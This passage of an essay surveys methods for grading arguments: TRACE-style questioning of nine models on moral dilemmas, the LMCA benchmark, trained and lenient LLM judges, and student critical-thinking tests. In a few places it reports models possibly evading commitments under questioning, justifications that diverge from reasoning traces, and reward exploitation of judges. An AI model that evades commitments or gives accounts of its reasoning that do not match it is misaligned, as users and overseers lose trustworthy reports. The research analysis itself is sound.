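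The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford raise a more basic objection, that an argument's strength depends on its content and hardly at all on its pattern. They would compute this strength from how probable the claim was beforehand and how well the evidence fits it. They are right that labelling an argument "expert opinion" doesn't establish how strong it is, but a grader can use the critical questions to find the relevant content. The lists of questions are somewhat ad hoc. Jean Wagemans, in an abstract on PhilArchive, calls Walton's questions about experts "useful, but fairly unsystematic", and Walton says that the six are only the basic ones, with further questions under them.

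### Models that ask the questions

Researchers first used critical questions to improve models' answers. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had a model question its own reasoning using Toulmin's scheme and correct any mistakes before replying. They reported better results in logic and mathematics. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained models to spell out the inferences in other people's arguments, which improved the models' performance on seven critical-thinking tasks.

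It is harder to tell whether a model asks good questions. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams built systems to write three questions about a short passage from a debate. In one passage, a speaker said that a certain form of capitalism had not generated "sufficient surpluses", so money flowed elsewhere. Asking how to measure a sufficient surplus counted as useful because the answer could weaken the argument, while asking whether the argument supported socialist policies counted as invalid. The winning system's questions were useful 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines.

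Three of the four best teams reported that argumentation schemes helped, but other teams saw no gain, and one found that its questions became rigid and formulaic. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's paper, tested the schemes with small models. Of the questions selected, 57.7 per cent were useful without schemes, 56.5 per cent with them, and 62.4 per cent when the system chose from a mixture of both. In another test, a model picking three questions out of eight did only slightly better than a random draw (59.3 per cent useful against 55.9), although a perfect picker would have reached 93.5 per cent. These models are old and small by now, but a system can evidently write good questions without being able to tell which ones are good.

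### Nine models under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, applied the questions to models' own moral arguments. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios, using only those its designers had classed as highly ambiguous. They designated no verdict as correct. They assessed how well each model could defend its decision, testing its reasoning trace and its justification separately.

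Their method has four phases, illustrated here with a made-up dilemma: "Your father is 81 and has early dementia. His doctor says he can still drive safely, but a neighbour saw him go through a red light. Without the car he would rarely see his friends. Do you report him to the licensing authority?"

In the first phase, the model answers freely. Suppose that in its trace the model weighs the father's independence against the danger to other people and concludes that the user shouldn't report him, but it gives the user a shorter justification: "His doctor says he can drive safely, so you shouldn't report him."

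In the second phase, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main scheme in each text. It chooses from thirteen schemes that Henselmans and colleagues considered most relevant to moral deliberation, and can fall back on about 45 others. The thirteen include arguments from expert opinion, popular opinion, analogy, consequences, distress, need for help and slippery slope, so about half resemble textbook fallacies. Here the judge would label the justification as expert opinion. It would probably label the trace as *value-based practical reasoning*, an argument for an action on the grounds that it serves a goal someone values. The judge then rewrites each scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma, without adding facts.

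In the third phase, the model answers the questions. It might reply to a question about whether the doctor's opinion rests on evidence: "The doctor may have checked only his memory. In that case, ask for a driving test first, and report him only if he fails and keeps driving." The model also answers a separate set of questions about the trace, which the researchers paste back into the conversation because models usually cannot see their earlier reasoning.

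In the fourth phase, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score every answer 0 (unmet), 0.5 (partly met) or 1 (fully met) on each of Govier's three criteria. The reply about the driving test is believable and relevant, but a judge might well give it a low score for grounds because it includes the admission that the doctor's opinion may not support the conclusion. The judges also score the defence as a whole for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Sufficiency here means that the defence deals adequately with the questioning, whereas Govier requires that the premises support the conclusion. A further score, commitment stability, records whether the model's position stayed the same, but it doesn't count towards failure.

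Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 sets of scores, which Henselmans and colleagues call cells. They lost 400 cells because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's trace and another 22 because of refusals and technical errors, leaving 6,778.

### How far the judges agreed

A defence fails if it gets the lowest score on any criterion, for any answer or overall. Each cell had about 21 scores, and one lowest score among them is enough for failure. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and human review settled the other 352.

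Only 18.2 per cent of cells were failures, so two judges who failed defences at random at that rate would still agree about 70 per cent of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.65, which is respectable, but the disagreements are concentrated in two models. The judges differed on 29.0 per cent of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30.3 per cent of those by Llama 3.3, and the kappa for each of these models is about 0.4. These two models also produced 67.8 per cent of all the failures, so the judges are least reliable on the models that most affect the results.

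| Model | Average score | Failed | Judges differed | Commitment stability | Same scheme in trace and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.90 | not measurable |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 29.0% | 0.53 | 62.5% |
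| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 4.5% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 30.3% | 0.62 | 58.0% |

Every model's average is well above 0.5, the score for partly meeting the criteria. Hardly any answers were irrelevant. Most failures were because a single answer had inadequate grounds or the defence as a whole was insufficient. Nobody put people through the same questioning, so it isn't clear whether a score of 0.8 is good by human standards.

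Henselmans and colleagues take the high averages as evidence against what they call the strong facsimile hypothesis, which holds that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning and that the imitation should collapse when someone challenges the individual steps. The models' arguments didn't collapse under such challenges. But a model that reached its verdict by some unrelated route could still answer questions about it afterwards, just as a good debater can defend an assigned side. The scores show that models can argue for their verdicts, but provide little evidence of how they reached them. The researchers also report, from separate work, that these models' moral verdicts are not coherent when the models act as agents.

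### Trace against justification

For all eight models with a readable trace (the model's working notes), the defence of the trace scored higher on average than the defence of the polished public justification. The gap was statistically clear on every criterion except the relevance of single answers, where nearly all scores were perfect.

The traces' advantage was also small. It was at most 0.037 on any criterion, which is like raising one score in every thirteen or fourteen by one level. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that a model writing for itself lists drawbacks and trade-offs that it omits when writing for a user. But the comparison wasn't equal, because the model could see both the trace and the justification when defending the trace, but only the justification when defending the justification. Traces were also usually longer, which gave the judges more material to credit. The researchers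 answer the point about length fairly well, since GLM 5.1 had the longest traces relative to its justifications and one of the smallest advantages. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect from the extra context. That effect could explain the whole gap, given how small it is. To test this, they propose pasting the justification back in the same way.

Anthropic and Google supply only summaries of what Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, so the "traces" for these two models were not their own words. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the trace and the justification for GPT-5.4, which had the best scores.

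More strikingly, the trace and the justification followed different schemes on at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model, and on 42 per cent for Llama 3.3. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both, at about 72 per cent of traces and 67 per cent of justifications. Arguments from consequences doubled, from about 8 per cent of traces to 16 per cent of justifications. In the example of the father, a model might reason in its trace about respecting his independence, then justify its answer by saying that he will decline faster if he loses his friends.

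Some of these differences may be noise. A single judge assigned all the schemes, and Henselmans and colleagues don't report how often it would give the same text the same label twice. Serving a value is also hard to distinguish from producing a good consequence. But random mislabelling would affect both texts alike, so it wouldn't explain why arguments from consequences are twice as common in justifications. The researchers attribute this to concrete outcomes being easier to defend in a short reply. If so, anyone who studied a model's ethics from its public answers would think it more concerned with consequences than its traces suggest.

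A model isn't necessarily being dishonest if its justification uses a different argument scheme from its reasoning trace. People often have several reasons for a decision and mention the one their listener is most likely to accept. The mismatch matters more when the reason in the justification played no part in the decision, but comparing schemes can't establish that, because the trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

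### Two readings of a hedge

The failure rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 are much higher than the others', but Llama's is partly due to a technical error. The model often failed to follow the instruction to mark where its answer began, so the software treated the whole response as the trace and the judges scored all of it.

Claude had the same average score as DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it failed about thirteen times as often. Claude scored about 0.95 for the acceptability of its claims, compared with DeepSeek's 0.77, but 0.26 for the sufficiency of its whole defence, compared with DeepSeek's 0.55. Its answers were easier to believe but gave less support to its verdict, as one would expect if it narrowed its claims under questioning. GPT-5.4 avoided this trade-off, scoring well on acceptability and highest of all the models on sufficiency.

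The wording of the defences supports the same conclusion. Across all the models, answers with poor grounds were about as long as those with good grounds, but they used words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" more often: 13.4 per thousand words, against 8.8 in the rest. Phrases of personal doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 34 per cent of defences with low sufficiency and 17 per cent of the others. Outright contradiction, which received the lowest score for commitment stability, occurred in only 2.1 per cent of cells. Claude's defences received the middle score, for hedging or weakening a position, 75 per cent of the time and the lowest score 9 per cent of the time.

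Henselmans and colleagues lean towards reading this as evasion. The models could have given a conditional verdict at the start, but they gave a firmer one and added the conditions only when challenged. Walton and Krabbe held that an arguer who escapes commitment whenever things get difficult makes the dialogue pointless. A user who had read only the justification would have received firmer advice than the model maintained when challenged.

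Yet the researchers also say that their rubric records only that a claim has narrowed, not whether the narrowing was justified or evasive. The case for justified narrowing is strong. They chose the dilemmas for their ambiguity, the scenarios are short, and neither the judge nor the model can look up whether the doctor tested the father's reactions. Walton would require the questioner to give evidence for some objections, but in this experiment the model has to answer them all. Often the only honest answer to such a question is "perhaps not", and a sensible arguer would then adjust the conclusion. The reply about the driving test is better advice than the original justification, but it could fail for insufficient grounds. TRACE's penalty for hedging has a similar flaw.

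If the narrowing is warranted, the original justification was too confident and the questioning corrected it. If it is evasion, the original justification may have been sound and the model abandoned it under pressure. Henselmans and colleagues searched the defences for phrases of open concession, such as "you're right", but 96.7 per cent contained none, so the search did not show which interpretation was correct. A closer reading of the defences might, by checking whether the narrowed claim names a fact that would change the verdict. "Report him only if he fails a driving test" names a fact the user can find out, while "This may not necessarily be right in every situation" gives the user nothing to check.

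Claude's result is also harder to interpret because Claude wrote all the questions and was one of the two judges. GPT-5.4, the other judge, failed Claude's defences on sufficiency about as often as Claude did, so it's unlikely that Claude was just too hard on itself. But the judges disagreed on nearly a third of the defences, despite their similar totals. GPT-5.4 also came first in the contest it was judging, though neither judge found more than a few failures in its defences. Henselmans and colleagues recommend a panel of at least four judges from different developers.

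One proposal for separating good concessions from bad ones is to give the model a role in which its decision affects someone, and let that person accept or reject its concessions. The daughter could say whether a driving test addresses her worry, and the neighbour could say whether it addresses his. This suits moral questions better than an anonymous judge does, but people also accept concessions that merely flatter them. The test would have to count flattering concessions against the model, and an ambiguous dilemma has no answer key for identifying them.

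## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

Philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides accept that some objections to it are serious and that others miss the point. An answer key may therefore be possible for individual arguments even when there is none for the conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at such a key, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It contains critiques of philosophical and political positions, each scored by human experts. A model scores the same critiques and does well if its scores correlate with the experts'.

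Cooper and Oesterheld's team call a question *conceptual* if nobody has a practical way to check the answer but people can still make progress by arguing about it. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it fails when utilities are infinite. If Alice has limited her theory to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and a reader can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Judging the objection requires knowing what Alice wrote, so LMCA always pairs a critique with the text it criticizes.

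### Seven ratings for one critique

In an invented example, a writer argues, "Promises to the dead bind nobody. A promise binds only because breaking it would hurt the person who received it, and nothing can hurt the dead." A critic replies, "Breaking a promise can be wrong even if it hurts nobody. Suppose you swear to keep a friend's secret, then tell it to a stranger abroad. She never finds out, but you have still wronged her. Most philosophers agree. Promising is a rich and complex practice."

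The table gives the seven ratings, which all run from 0 to 1, and the scores that a rater might give this critique.

| Rating | Question for the rater | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false? | 1 |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | 0.6 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? | 0.86 |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? | 1 |
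| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? (0 is best) | 0.15 |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? (a description, not a merit) | 1 |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? | 0.55 |

The critic attacks the premise that a promise binds only because breaking it would hurt someone. The argument fails without that premise, so centrality is 1. The secret is a good counterexample, but a defender could reply that telling it hurts the friend by damaging her interests, even if she never finds out. The critic could have blocked this reply by adding that the dead had interests too. Since the critic didn't, 0.6 is a reasonable score for strength.

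When raters cannot easily check a claim, they score its correctness as the probability that it is true. Suppose a rater is 90 per cent confident in the main argument, which makes up nine tenths of the critique's claims, and 50 per cent confident in the remaining claim, that most philosophers agree. Correctness is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86. The critique's last sentence is dead weight, but the appeal to philosophers is not, because the rubric counts even a bad argument as an attempt at an argument.

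The overall rating starts as strength times centrality, here 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, so a reader who found the argument fully convincing should become about 60 per cent less convinced. Raters then adjust the rating for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Here they might raise it for the example of the secret and lower it for the critic's last two sentences, ending at 0.55.

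Sometimes a rater can calculate centrality. If a position offers two independent reasons, either of which would be enough to establish the conclusion, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion has a 75 per cent chance. Refuting one reason lowers that to 50 per cent, a loss of a third, so the centrality is about 0.33. More often, raters can't tell whether a critique refutes a minor claim or fails to refute a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore ignore disagreements over how to divide the score between strength and centrality, and compare only the product of the two.

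Hedging lowers a critique's score very little under this rubric. "This premise is false" and "this premise may be false" get the same centrality rating, and the same strength rating if the same reasons follow. The rater judges how convincing the reasons are and disregards how confident the critic sounds, which avoids the fault in TRACE's treatment of qualifiers.

Appeals to authority earn no strength under LMCA's rule. A critique that said only "most philosophers think promises to the dead are binding" would score about 0 overall, even if it were true. Walton would let such an appeal stand until someone asked a critical question its proponent couldn't answer. One such question is whether other experts agree. In philosophy they usually don't, so LMCA's stricter rule makes sense there, but it would be a bad rule for grading medical advice.

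Govier's three conditions are still recognisable. Centrality resembles relevance, but it comes in degrees and concerns one specific text. Strength covers sufficiency and part of acceptability, because a reason nobody should believe cannot refute anything. Correctness is closer to truth than to acceptability. But when raters judge claims about what is intuitive, they combine their own intuition with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive, which amounts to judging acceptability.

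LMCA's scores combine differently from Govier's conditions. For Govier, an argument that fails one condition is not cogent, and Henselmans and colleagues failed a whole defence for a single lowest score. In LMCA, a sound objection presented with nine bad ones keeps the product it would have had alone, and the bad ones lower only the correctness and overall ratings. This suits someone looking for flaws in a theory, who wants the one good objection even if many bad ones come with it. It is less useful to someone seeking advice, who would have to work out which of the ten objections to believe.

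### A critique that fooled a model

One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from plain facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it whether or not Bertie had any such duty, so the objection fails even though it sounds right. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave it 0.9. According to another critique, the moral claim is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The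 experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

### One main rater, and eight hours of discussion

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset currently has 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld rated those 16. That leaves at most 679 ratings from anyone else, so more than half of the critiques have only one rater.

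The team collected positions from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework, and had models write others. In the 2025 version, models wrote about half of the critiques. A short item takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Raters don't see who wrote a critique, though they can often tell when a model did.

To see how much the scores depended on the rater, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique, not merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, with the overall rating counting for half.

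| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after rechecking alone | 0.077 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Discussion brought the raters noticeably closer, but most of Cooper's movement toward the others came before the meetings, when she reviewed her own ratings. She could see LLM judges' scores during this review, but thought they helped little. Much of the early disagreement therefore seems to have come from haste and misreading. For example, large gaps on correctness often arose because a rater had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true. The distances after discussion slightly understate the remaining disagreement, since the average includes each rater's own final scores.

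Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a critique of the view that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, and that poverty therefore doesn't. According to the critique, it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling the rater found this comparison. Another concerned the objection that ethnic housing quotas override people's right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such quotas would already have considered this. In the third case, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible.

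### What the models score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge could not match them exactly. Cooper and Oesterheld's team estimate from the agreement between experts that an ideal judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85.

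Correlation ignores how generous a judge is. A model that halved every expert rating and added 0.5 would score 100, even though it would give worthless critiques 0.5. So a score of 100 would not quite mean that a model had perfectly replicated the human ratings, as Cooper and colleagues say it would.

LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD makes up 20 per cent and tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. The other 20 per cent comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, such as how to deal with a near copy of oneself. The estimated ceiling is 85 for LMCA and 100 for the other two parts, so the estimated ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

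In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Models had little room left to improve on the decision theory questions, where Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent right, but the best LMCA scores were still well below 85. If the trend continues, the team expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

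A model could get a high LMCA score without judging arguments well. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. A model that only recognised who wrote each critique would therefore get a good part of the marks.

### Training a judge on the ratings

This shortcut matters even more when researchers use the ratings for training. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to rate LMCA critiques with a single digit and no written reasoning. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so 60 per cent on 7 and 40 per cent on 8 counts as 7.4. Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If they had trained only on the average, the model could have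 matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

Errors were measured by comparing critiques of the same position. If the expert rated two critiques 0.8 and 0.3 and the model ranks them the wrong way round, the error is the difference, 0.5. A tie counts as half that error, and the right order counts as zero. Training reduced the model's error on critiques it had not seen in all five splits of the data, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. In a longer run on one split, training on only 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

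The gains were mostly on bad critiques. The table covers those in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more, before | Scored 0.9 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The fall to zero came with an improved ranking, which lowering every score could not have produced. The fall alone could mean only that the model had learned to give low scores, because the average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was only a little over 0.3 and a model would quickly learn that most critiques are poor.

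The difference between 29 and 10 per cent is harder to interpret. The untrained model may have rated machine prose too highly because it is fluent and sounds confident. But the way the team built LMCA would also produce such a gap. They had models write many critiques and LLM judges score them, then picked by hand from those the judges disagreed about or rated highly. Weak model-written critiques were therefore included partly because a judge had overrated them, while human-written ones did not go through this filter. The researchers consider the effect fairly weak, because nobody selected critiques that Qwen would overrate. Still, different models may well overrate the same critiques, and the two percentages correspond to only about 17 and 4 critiques. A random sample of model-written critiques would give a better estimate.

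The researchers also reworded the critiques to test whether the trained judge had merely memorised how weak ones are phrased. The judge kept its advantage, which it should have lost if it had only memorised phrasing. Even the untrained model gave the reworded critiques nearly the same ratings as the originals, which suggests that wording wasn't the main cause of its errors.

Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The longer run cut the Mandarin error from 0.098 to 0.055, almost the same as in English, though the researchers tried this on only one split. A judge could still rely on superficial features that survive rewriting and translation, such as the order of a critique's points. The researchers hope to use such judges as a reward in training, and expect models to exploit these weaknesses.

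### A judge that accepts too much

Philosophers since Plato have tested definitions by looking for counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this with 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model gives a counterexample to a simple definition, another revises the definition to handle it, and the cycle repeats.

Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60 per cent. A person and the model disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of these cases the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

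One definition of a game didn't cover children's make-believe without fixed rules. Claude accepted this as a counterexample, arguing that developmental psychologists and game theorists call make-believe a game. Four of the five people replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game, so the definition correctly excluded it. LMCA's raters would have rated Claude's appeal to psychologists as having no strength.

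Measures of agreement can hide this leniency. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 between Claude and the majority of the human raters, higher than for any pair of human raters (0.10 to 0.38). By that measure Claude looks like a good sixth rater, but it accepted about twice as many counterexamples as the average human rater.

Bad counterexamples also do damage, because each one prompts a repair the definition may not have needed. Over 50 rounds with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Claude's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped rising after the second round, and the share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Claude was lenient, so the shares that were actually valid were probably lower. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the same game, so philosophers might also run out of good counterexamples within 50 rounds.

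### Quality or shared taste?

Most of LMCA's raters are on the team that built it, which is based at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for prospective research fellows, lists the team's interests as AI safety strategy, decision theory and "acausal" interactions, meaning cooperation between agents that cannot affect one another. Few academic philosophers work on that combination. Oesterheld also wrote most of the decision theory questions and Cooper checked them, so four fifths of the Conceptual Reasoning Index depends heavily on these two people's judgement.

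Such raters may share blind spots as well as standards. One position in LMCA is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. The raters weren't sure whether to take this at face value and score it as fairly strong, or to mark it down because of well-known objections to the principle. A philosopher who accepts the principle has answers to those objections and would probably score the critique higher.

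Cooper and colleagues reply that differences in intuition and in views about the conclusion caused far less disagreement than differences in interpretation. In one case, raters with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was. They conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions substantially reduces subjectivity but does not eliminate it, and accept that other raters might have produced different results.

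This is good evidence that the raters weren't just favoring their own side. But it comes entirely from disagreements within the group, and like-minded raters would rarely disagree over intuitions. A better test would be to have a Kantian, a theologian and a lawyer score a sample with the same rubric, without seeing the existing ratings. The low agreement in the Counterexample Game gives some reason to expect their scores to vary more, although the raters there had no long discussions and gave yes-or-no verdicts, often on borderline cases.

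Raters' taste probably matters least at the bottom of the scale. The first critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument fails for a reason that anyone trained in logic can check, whatever they think about ethics. Cooper and Oesterheld's team could usually explain why one rater had given a strength of 0.01 and another 0.1, but they sometimes found no concrete reason for modest differences between about 0.2 and 0.8. The trained judge also improved mostly on very weak critiques. LMCA is therefore better evidence that a model can reject a bad argument than that it can choose between two decent ones.

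## Critical-thinking tests and marking schemes built for students

LMCA's answer key is based on the judgement of a few people with similar interests. Educators have much more experience marking arguments, and they have published tests of "critical thinking" since the 1930s. Researchers now use these tests and marking schemes with language models, which sometimes take the tests but more often do the marking.

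### What the tests are meant to measure

In December 1987 a committee of the American Philosophical Association asked the philosopher Peter Facione to review critical thinking and its assessment. According to the Center for Assessment (2021), 46 experts took part by correspondence. The result is usually called the Delphi report, after a survey method in which panellists answer in rounds and see one another's replies. Facione (1990) reports that the panel agreed to define critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment". This judgement produces interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, and the thinker can explain the basis for it. By this definition, stopping to check the date on a forecast is part of critical thinking, although it loses marks under TRACE.

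Being able to think critically is different from being inclined to. Facione wrote a multiple-choice test of the ability, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and helped write a separate inventory of the inclination, with 75 statements to agree or disagree with. For example, agreeing with a statement about going with four reasons in favour over one against lowers the score for truth-seeking, since the one reason may outweigh the four. Almost 8,000 students took both tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* reports only a weak correlation between the two scores. A model could also have the ability without the inclination. If it is prompted to look for objections, its answer shows that it can find them, but not that it would have looked unprompted.

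### The Watson-Glaser and its answer key

Employers around the world use the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal to decide whom to hire and promote. Its five multiple-choice sections cover drawing inferences, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpretation and evaluating arguments. Possin (2014), in *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, checked the official answers as a teacher of critical thinking would. The table shows four answers he disputes.

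| Section | Item | Official answer | Possin's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 200 young teenagers chose to attend a weekend conference on race relations and world peace. They were keener on social problems than most teenagers. | Probably true | It is true beyond reasonable doubt. That some may have wanted a weekend away is only a possibility. |
| Assumptions | A traveller to South America gets a typhoid vaccination to be sure of avoiding the disease. Does this assume that typhoid is commoner there than at home? | Yes | Not necessarily. The traveller may just not want to fall ill on an expensive trip. |
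| Deduction | A school system has 52 classes of 10 to 40 pupils. It has at least 550 pupils. | Follows | Only 520 follows. |
| Evaluating arguments | We should keep air and water standards, because lowering them will inevitably cost lives. | Strong | So does driving. The argument needs to say how many lives. |

The item about pupils is a plain mistake, and the publisher left it out of later versions. Possin objects mainly to the instructions, which at one point tell test-takers to judge whether a conclusion "logically follows beyond a reasonable doubt". Logicians use "logically follows" to mean deductive validity, but "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires only strong evidence. Someone who has just taken a logic course may apply the stricter standard and lose marks for it. Even Govier concluded that the test leaves out inductive reasoning, though Possin counts three of the five sections as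 testing it.

Four of the sections offer only two answers per question, and the other offers five. If each section has 16 questions, as in the 80-question version, random guessing should score about 44 per cent. A sceptic who never accepts anything as a good reason for anything else would score 45 or 46 per cent on the versions Possin checked.

Testers call a test *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if its scores mean what people take them to mean (logicians use the word differently). The publisher's manual cites correlations with job performance as evidence of validity. Possin accepts that these correlations explain the test's popularity with employers, but points out that people who are good at tests in general might also do well at work. Ennis, in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*, recommends that anyone choosing such a test first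 take it and compare their answers with the key.

### Written answers and the VALUE rubric

Written tests avoid some of these problems because the marker can see the student's reasons. In the Ennis-Weir essay test, the student replies to the argument in a fictional letter. If the letter writer proposed closing a swimming pool because only twelve people came one Monday in January, a good reply would point out that one winter Monday is a poor sample. The Halpern test also asks for written responses to everyday situations.

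Universities also mark ordinary coursework for critical thinking. The *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric*, from the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), has five rows: explaining the issue, using evidence, considering context and assumptions, taking a position, and drawing conclusions. Each row is scored from 1 to 4, with 0 for work below level 1. This is the row for evidence, slightly condensed.

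| Score | Use of sources | Treatment of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Interprets and evaluates them enough for a comprehensive analysis | Questions their views thoroughly |
| 3 | Enough for a coherent analysis | Treats their views as open to question |
| 2 | Some interpretation, but too little for a coherent analysis | Takes their views mostly as fact |
| 1 | No interpretation | Takes their views as fact |

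A student has to meet the whole description of a score to get it. An essay that accepts a well-established medical finding without questioning it therefore can't score above 2, even if accepting it is reasonable, while an essay that raises many weak doubts might get a 4. Walton's critical questions are a better guide here, because a good answer to one settles the doubt it raises.

Another rule, which matters more for machines, is that scorers should resist judging whether the content is accurate. It appears in UT Tyler's *VALUE Rubric Scoring Guidelines* (2020), notes from the association's own training course. The rule is sensible when a historian has to score essays on biochemistry. But a model can write a clear, balanced and well-organised essay around a false claim, and a scorer following the rule would have no reason to mark it down.

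Agreement between scorers is moderate. AAC&U's *On Solid Ground* (2017) reports inter-rater reliability of 0.64 to 0.70 across the rows of the critical thinking rubric, but AAC&U has a stake in the result. *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023) notes that earlier research found low kappas for another rubric in the same family.

### Eight criteria, and how often students break them

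Hoffmann drew up a more detailed checklist from years of marking students' argument maps, diagrams that link each conclusion to its premises. Hoffmann and Catrambone expanded acceptability, relevance and sufficiency into eight questions, asked in a fixed order so that a marker doesn't waste time weighing reasons for a conclusion that makes no sense. They counted violations in two settings. In 2018 Hoffmann alone graded 475 arguments from team projects. In 2019 two trained coders, whose reliability ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, assessed 215 arguments that 95 students wrote in class for assigned conclusions.

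| Question | Fault counted | Team projects | Class exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the conclusion clear? | Unclear conclusions | 3.8% | not counted |
| 2. Is each premise clear? | Unclear premises | not counted | 1.9% |
| 3. Is each premise acceptable? | Unacceptable premises | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 4. Does some reason address each part of the conclusion? | Parts with no reason | 20.1% | 27.9% |
| 5. Is each premise relevant? | Irrelevant premises | 20.7% | 11.0% |
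| 6. Are the reasons sufficient? | Parts with a reason, but not enough | 34.6% | 34.7% |
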